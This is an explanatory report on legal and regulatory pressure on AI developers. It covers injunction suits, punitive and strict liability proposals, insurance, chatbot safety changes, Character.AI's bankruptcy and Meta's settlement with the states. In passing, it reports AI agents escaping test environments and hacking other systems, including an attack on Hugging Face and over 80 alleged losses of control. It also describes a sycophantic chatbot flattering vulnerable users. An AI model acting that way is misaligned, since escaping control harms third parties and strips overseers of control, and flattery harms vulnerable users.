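Frontier developers are closer to the airlines in one respect, because they test models for dangerous biological knowledge and add safeguards against misuse. They have also warned the public. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, and Anthropic's list ran to almost 70,000 words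 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The warning therefore shows that Anthropic foresaw a catastrophe in general terms, but it is poor evidence of how likely one is.

Causation would be harder to prove than in a suicide case. The developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with textbooks and a search engine. Experiments that compare novices with and without a model could help test that argument. If 2 in 100 succeeded without the model and 6 in 100 succeeded with it, about two-thirds of the successes with the model would not have happened without it, which is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard.

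In *Lyons*, Judge Seeborg distinguished the danger to users from the danger to others, which suggests another limit on what carries over from the chatbot cases. Evidence that a developer knew its model flattered lonely people would not show that it knew the model could help make a pathogen. Safety test records would matter in both kinds of case, but a plaintiff would need different records for each.

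### Suits to prevent future harm

The nonprofits that sued on 12 November want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They are not seeking compensation. The groups, which include Public Citizen, allege that the companies violate the Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices the groups call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

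Damages compensate for past harm, but to get an injunction (a court order to act or stop acting), the nonprofits need to persuade a judge that serious harm is likely without one. They can cite the agent incidents and the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That estimate is about AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any one defendant's next model. The incidents are better evidence, but they would more easily justify an order to isolate and monitor tests than a freeze on all new models.

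A preventive suit has a major advantage when the potential harm is catastrophic, because it does not depend on the developer being able to pay afterwards. The nonprofits also do not have to prove that a particular model injured a particular person. A judge would decide their case, since the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that the Unfair Competition Law gives no right to a jury trial.

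They still have to show that they lost money or property, and the loss they claim is the resources the threat forced them to divert from other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted similar costs from a doctors' group that had responded to a threat to its existing mission. An organisation cannot count money it spent on the lawsuit itself.

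The request for a freeze faces more serious problems. No statute expressly forbids a company to build superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to rest much of their case on broad ideas such as nuisance and unfairness. Judges can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to make complicated policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to supervise nursing home staffing, which a state agency already regulated. The nonprofits can reply that no agency has comparable authority over frontier AI. But halting the work of five of the largest AI companies would be a much bigger policy decision than setting staffing levels in nursing homes.

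Private plaintiffs could also struggle to afford a temporary injunction. In California, they generally have to provide a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, and few nonprofits could cover a frontier developer's losses from a pause. The state doesn't have to provide a bond, so California's attorney general is better placed to ask for a temporary injunction.

No defendant had responded to the nonprofits by 13 November, and no ruling had emerged by early December. In September, Florida had similarly asked a Highlands County judge to halt OpenAI's model development, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that this motion was still pending in mid-November and that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after Florida filed it. A judge can still prohibit conduct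 that a company has stopped but might resume, although the pause might make an order seem unnecessary.

The defendants also face legal pressure not to slow AI development together. CBS News reported that plaintiffs in a separate suit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to do so.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Courts cannot make developers pay for the worst AI disasters after they happen. After human extinction, for instance, nobody would be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that could not feasibly be compensated. He wants courts to charge developers for these uninsurable risks in advance, by adding punitive damages to awards over smaller, related accidents.

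Suppose a developer's conduct has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the same conduct is expected to cause ten smaller accidents that lead to successful suits, a court would add $100 million to each award.

Weil wrote in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the paper, that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, punitive damages for the Hugging Face attack could be large, because better isolation of test environments might have prevented it and could also prevent a more dangerous escape. Adam Raine's parents would get little or nothing in punitive damages, because a less sycophantic ChatGPT might have saved him but would do little to stop a biological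 attack.

Weil concedes that existing law does not allow this, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness and no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but that legislation is more likely.

Legislation might not be enough, because the Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. A punitive award of $100 million in a case with $2 million of actual harm would be 50 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. A legislature could try to avoid these limits by charging developers a fee for risky training, but that would be regulation, not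 tort law.

The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in 100, each award would rise by $1 billion, but at 1 in 100,000 it would rise by only $1 million. A jury would have to choose among experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

Weil accepts that his proposal would not work well if small accidents rarely came before large ones. Suppose the expected number of smaller cases were 0.1 instead of ten. The damages in each would then have to be $10 billion, which might bankrupt the developer, and usually there would be no case. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely.

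This objection is weaker for agents than for biological weapons. OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that small escapes are fairly common, even if few cause enough damage for a lawsuit. If a model can help create a pathogen, courts might see no smaller cases before the first attack.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until lawmakers introduce proper regulation of frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. His case is strongest for harms that courts can trace and developers can pay for. For the largest disasters, he relies on a kind of punitive damages that no court has yet awarded.

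### Abnormally dangerous activities

Punitive damages would have little effect if plaintiffs could not win the smaller cases. Under negligence law, plaintiffs have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and Weil notes that courts do not count refraining from building the system as one. He therefore also wants strict liability for training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable models. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

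Courts already impose strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the California Supreme Court held a pest exterminator liable, without requiring proof of carelessness, after cyanide gas spread through a building and poisoned a pharmacy worker. A similar claim against an AI developer would also avoid the argument over whether a model is a product, because it would depend on the developer's activity.

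Many AI accidents look preventable, which makes it harder for plaintiffs to argue for strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car, and a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. California argues that OpenAI caused the Hugging Face attack by using a flawed test environment without proper oversight. If California is right, negligence law can deal with the attack, and the attack is weak evidence that frontier AI is dangerous even when developers are careful.

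The nonprofits' allegation that there is no reliable way to control these systems fits the doctrine better. To show that its work is not abnormally dangerous, a developer would have to argue that good precautions work, and it could then be asked why it did not take them.

The doctrine also requires a risk of physical harm, so it would help the victims of a pandemic more than a company whose data an agent copied. It would not help either of them collect damages that a bankrupt developer has no money to pay.

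### Insurance and a federal backstop

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address part of the payment problem, with required cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it might insist on precautions that an optimistic developer would skip. Unlike punitive damages, the insurance requirement would take effect before the first accident.

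Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows how hard such insurance would be to buy. The company wrote that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The nonprofits read an amended version of the filing as an admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the capacity.

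Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised to cover some losses for others without a cap, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Requiring insurance against a $1 trillion loss would in effect ban frontier models, because nobody could buy the policy. A smaller requirement, such as $5 billion, would be more realistic and would still bring in an outside inspector, but it would leave 99.5% of a $1 trillion loss uninsured.

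The federal government could cover losses above that level, as it has done in other industries. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plant operators buy private insurance and must all contribute if one of them has an accident whose damages exceed that insurance. The act limits the industry's liability to the total available, about $16 billion, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation. A similar AI pool would depend on a few large contributions, because there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors. A $16 billion pool would also cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

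Congress can also act after a disaster. Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, it limited the airlines' liability and created a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. The families who accepted payments gave up their right to sue the airlines. A fund like this pays victims faster and more reliably than a lawsuit against a bankrupt company, but taxpayers pay for it.

If AI developers expected such a rescue, they would have less reason to prevent the disaster. The government could charge them for the protection in advance, and charge less for safer models. To set those prices, it would need the same estimates of catastrophic risk that make Weil's punitive damages so difficult to calculate.

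## Whether lawsuits or regulation have changed safety practice more

The changes chatbot makers have made under pressure are on record, although nobody can yet reliably measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. Since 2024, these companies have added parental controls, crisis alerts and limits on minors. Lawsuits and press reports probably explain much of the timing. Government powers better explain changes in how companies test and release their most capable models.

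### Safety changes and what came before them

| Date | Change | Shortly before | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Meta stops its chatbots discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers | Reuters report on Meta's internal chatbot rules; Senate inquiry; letter from 44 attorneys general | Learning how young people use the tools |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine* suit; letter from two attorneys general; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Helping families choose suitable settings |
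| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI reports retraining ChatGPT to handle distress | The same events; California enacts SB 243 | Recognising distress and guiding people to support |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI completes its ban on open-ended chat for minors, announced on 29 October | New suits; FTC inquiry; SB 243; Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors | News reports and questions from regulators |
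| 18 December 2025 | Anthropic describes a self-harm detector and crisis banner for Claude | SB 243 about to take effect | Supporting people who turn to Claude in distress |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages | Seven more suits; SB 243 takes effect | Giving teenagers suitable safeguards |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters | New Mexico's case against Meta about to go to trial | Building a version with parental controls |
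| April 2026 | Google makes crisis lines easier to reach from Gemini | *Gavalas* suit | Connecting people with help faster |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI lets adults name a contact to alert in a crisis | Suits over adults' deaths; Tumbler Ridge suits | Social connection helps prevent suicide |

Character.AI had made smaller changes earlier. After the first suits, it added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

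### What the dates can show

OpenAI's August 2025 post on people in crisis contains good evidence that outside events affected when it was published. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. It published the post on the day the Raines sued.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. It said the work "has already been underway" and that it had started building features for families earlier that year. If so, the suit may have sped up the controls, or only their announcement, without being the reason for them. Product plans from before August 2025 would help settle this.

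The dates are also weak evidence because somebody sued, investigated or publicly criticised OpenAI almost every month from August 2025 onwards. Nearly any safety change would have followed one of these events, even if none of them had caused it.

Some of the pressure on OpenAI came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had unusual leverage because the company could not easily complete its planned restructuring without them. They wrote to OpenAI about child safety in September 2025, while they were reviewing that plan. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) lists both attorneys general among the people who helped inform its approach. The controls also followed the Raines' lawsuit, as The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) points out.

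Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. OpenAI announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on 16 September, the day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to the Senate. But when the feature arrived in January, Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content. To offer such content, a company has to know which users are adults, whether or not anyone has sued it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites both protecting teenagers and treating adults like adults as reasons for the feature.

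A safety change is stronger evidence of a lawsuit's influence if it closely matches an allegation than if it merely came after the filing. The Raines accuse OpenAI of testing GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Parental controls could not have helped the adults whose families sued in November 2025, but the alerts described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) might have. If the user has opted in and trained reviewers see a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user's chosen contact that self-harm came up, without sharing the conversation.

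Even here, OpenAI could have noticed the same gaps without being sued. Its February post promised to keep improving the technology "independent of any litigation", but a defendant has good reason to write that whatever its motives, because crediting a lawsuit might sound like an admission.

### Comparisons between companies, places and kinds of risk

Anthropic offers a partial comparison with companies that had been sued. No family appears to have sued it over a Claude user's death before it added the crisis banner, so a developer can make this kind of change without being a defendant. However, Anthropic may have been responding to the complaints against OpenAI, which it could read, or to SB 243, which was two weeks from taking effect. Anthropic also requires its users to be adults, so it had less need for parental controls.

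Press coverage appears to have prompted Meta's August 2025 safety changes. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Senators and attorneys general reacted to that report, but no lawsuit over a death linked to Meta's chatbots explains the timing.

Changes that a company makes only where a law or order applies are clearer evidence, because the legal duty is then the most likely reason. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding age declarations for Italian users. In January 2026, while several governments were investigating Grok, X began to block it from creating images of real people in underwear or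 bikinis, but only in places where such images are illegal.

OpenAI did not limit its main chatbot changes in this way. It offered parental controls to all ChatGPT users, not just Californians, so SB 243 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a local law can still prompt a global launch, because one version of a product is often cheaper to run than several. Local law may also affect details such as the minimum age for a trusted contact, which is 18 in most of the world but 19 in South Korea.

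For other developers, the most useful contrast is between consumer chat and frontier testing. The chatbot suits have coincided with many changes for teenagers and distressed users, but they explain little about why developers test whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for catastrophic risk in 2023, before Garcia filed suit. They did so after voluntary commitments to the White House and growing government interest in such risks.

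In 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries that help ChatGPT notice danger that builds up over time. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and the company may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If those methods carry over, lawsuits over suicides will have contributed indirectly to frontier safety.

The cause of OpenAI's recent slowdown in frontier development is harder to identify. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the slowdown is not a pause on all research, training or products. The slowdown followed both the Hugging Face attack and Florida's request for a court order. The attack seems the more direct reason because it exposed a fault in the testing, but no public information shows how much each contributed.

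Lawsuits therefore plausibly explain the speed of OpenAI's parental controls, its tests of long conversations and its alerts for adults. Press reports best explain Meta's first restrictions, and regulators' actions explain the changes made only in particular countries. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors probably had several causes. The company cited news reports and regulators, but not the lawsuits, as reasons for the ban, and it agreed to settle five of the lawsuits about two months later.

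### What regulators can do in December 2026

In September 2025 the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, began by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. It used a power to study industries, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's 2026 investigation is more serious. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The 2025 inquiry did not include Anthropic, so the agency's interest has spread beyond children's use of companion chatbots.

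California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human;
- publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users; and
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

SB 243 also creates lawsuits, because a user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Megan Garcia campaigned for the bill after filing her suit, so what SB 243 achieved is partly a result of *Garcia*.

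On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. The Commission has not yet fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers, so it is unclear how it will use them.

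The US government has already affected model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

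The withdrawal is the clearest example of outside pressure changing a frontier developer's conduct, because Anthropic had little choice. No chatbot suit has removed a model from the market that quickly. The withdrawal shows that the government has power over a developer, but it doesn't show that safety improved, and outsiders know little about what the government checked before the models returned.

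### Pressure from insurers and investors

Insurers could turn lawsuits into safety requirements by charging careful developers less, but so far many have tried to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the developer to pay for more of the harm, but does not specify which precautions to take. No insurer appears to have publicly required a frontier developer to change a model.

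Investors can learn about legal risk before a company pays any damages. Listed companies generally have to record a loss once it is probable and they can estimate it. When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, it told investors to expect a charge that quarter of about $10 billion, which its earlier forecast had not included. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, now faces similar duties. It has warned that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

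Warning investors about a danger gives directors a reason to ask what managers are doing about it, because shareholders may sue if the company hides how serious it is, though the warning is not itself a safety measure.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists disagree about whether product liability makes products safer. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argues that the benefits of product liability may not justify its costs for widely sold products. Manufacturers of such products already fear losing customers, and regulators often set safety standards for them. Lawsuits add about a dollar in legal and administrative costs for every dollar that victims receive. Polinsky and Shavell found only a few statistical studies of liability's effect on safety, covering small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines, and none showed that liability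 had reduced accidents.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell had underestimated the benefits of liability and trusted markets and regulators too much. They also argued that the law gives injured people a way to hold manufacturers to account, a benefit that accident rates do not measure. Polinsky and Shavell answered that scepticism about product liability was still justified, because its costs were large and its safety benefits unproven.

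Other research is mixed. *Designing Safer Products* (Eads and Reuter, 1983), based on interviews with large manufacturers, found that liability influenced design more than other outside pressures did, but gave engineers only a vague instruction to be careful. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examined a 1994 law that ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old. Accidents became about 14% less likely when that protection began, perhaps because owners and pilots took more care. By contrast, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages.

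The aircraft result probably does not apply to a suicidal teenager, who is unable to take more care. It might apply to a business that can supervise its own AI agents.

Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning also supports chatbot suits more than their conclusion suggests. Their argument against liability depends partly on customers punishing unsafe products, but users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and some paying subscribers objected when OpenAI withdrew it. The argument also depends on regulation, and the United States had almost no rules on chatbots' replies to suicidal users when Adam Raine died. It will become stronger if statutes like SB 243 work well.

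Liability can also reduce the supply of useful products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened after suits over jaw implants in the early 1990s extended to raw material suppliers. Large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patents for implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. A frontier developer that feared suits over other companies' apps could similarly refuse to serve mental health apps, including good ones.

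### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's account of a court filing, reports that computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. In 2024, when Garcia sued, computing cost $13.8 million a month. The company would have lost money even without the lawsuits, though legal costs made its position worse.

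Injured users now have to compete for whatever assets the company has left. A bankruptcy filing automatically freezes most suits against the company, including discovery, so it can delay both payment and the release of internal documents. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer in such a sale generally gets the app without the old debts, and people with claims have to seek payment from the sale proceeds.

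Those proceeds will be modest. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that one bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, and that Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and some other assets. The court had not approved either sale by 5 December. Nine awards as large as the one in *K.G.M.* would exceed the two offers combined, even if the company had no other debts, though insurance might add to the money available.

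Character.ai told the bankruptcy court that its roughly 163 million current and past users are not creditors, and that it would inform them through its blog and app instead of writing to each of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Someone who stopped using the app after being harmed, and has not yet sued, could easily miss the notice and then a deadline for claims.

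Regulators can still influence what happens to the app. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The winning bid excludes minors' accounts from the sale. The states' notice may have contributed to that term, but the company had stopped open-ended chat for minors a year earlier.

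OpenAI and Google can pay far more than Character Technologies, so the bankruptcy matters most for apps that run on other companies' models. Character Technologies had itself begun to save money by adapting open-weight models instead of training its own. When such a company fails, plaintiffs have a strong reason to sue the model's developer. Google was already a defendant in *Garcia*, and the freeze on lawsuits during bankruptcy does not normally protect the bankrupt company's co-defendants.

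### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's August 2026 settlement shows that lawsuits can also produce detailed rules of conduct. The company settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories less than ten days into a trial due to last through October, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A judge approved the settlement the next day.

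Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. The apps will block most use between midnight and 6am and mute most notifications during school hours. Most of the terms last ten years.

OpenAI's parental controls are much weaker than these rules. They include quiet hours, but a parent has to set them, and can do so only after the teenager has agreed to link their accounts. The teenager can later unlink the accounts, although ChatGPT will notify the parent. OpenAI can also change or remove the controls at any time, while Meta would be accountable to the states.

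The settlement also passes the geographical test. Its protections apply automatically in the participating states and territories, so a teenager in one of the three other states has no such guarantee. The best explanation for the new defaults is therefore the settlement rather than a general change of policy. But the suits may not have been the only reason Meta signed. Bansal and Hendrix report that James Steyer of Common Sense Media credited both the evidence emerging at trial and pending legislation in California.

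Meta also used the settlement to pressure its rivals. It says about $5.3 billion of the roughly $18 billion total depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. The states could bind only the company they had sued, while a regulator could have imposed the same rules on every platform.

If the states suing OpenAI won default quiet hours or a fixed limit on teenagers' sessions, an auditor could easily check those settings. A promise to make ChatGPT less sycophantic would be harder to enforce, because the parties would have to agree on a test and keep updating it as the models changed. Under Meta's settlement, the auditor can report problems to the states, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Critics told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parental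 controls and does not restrict infinite scroll.
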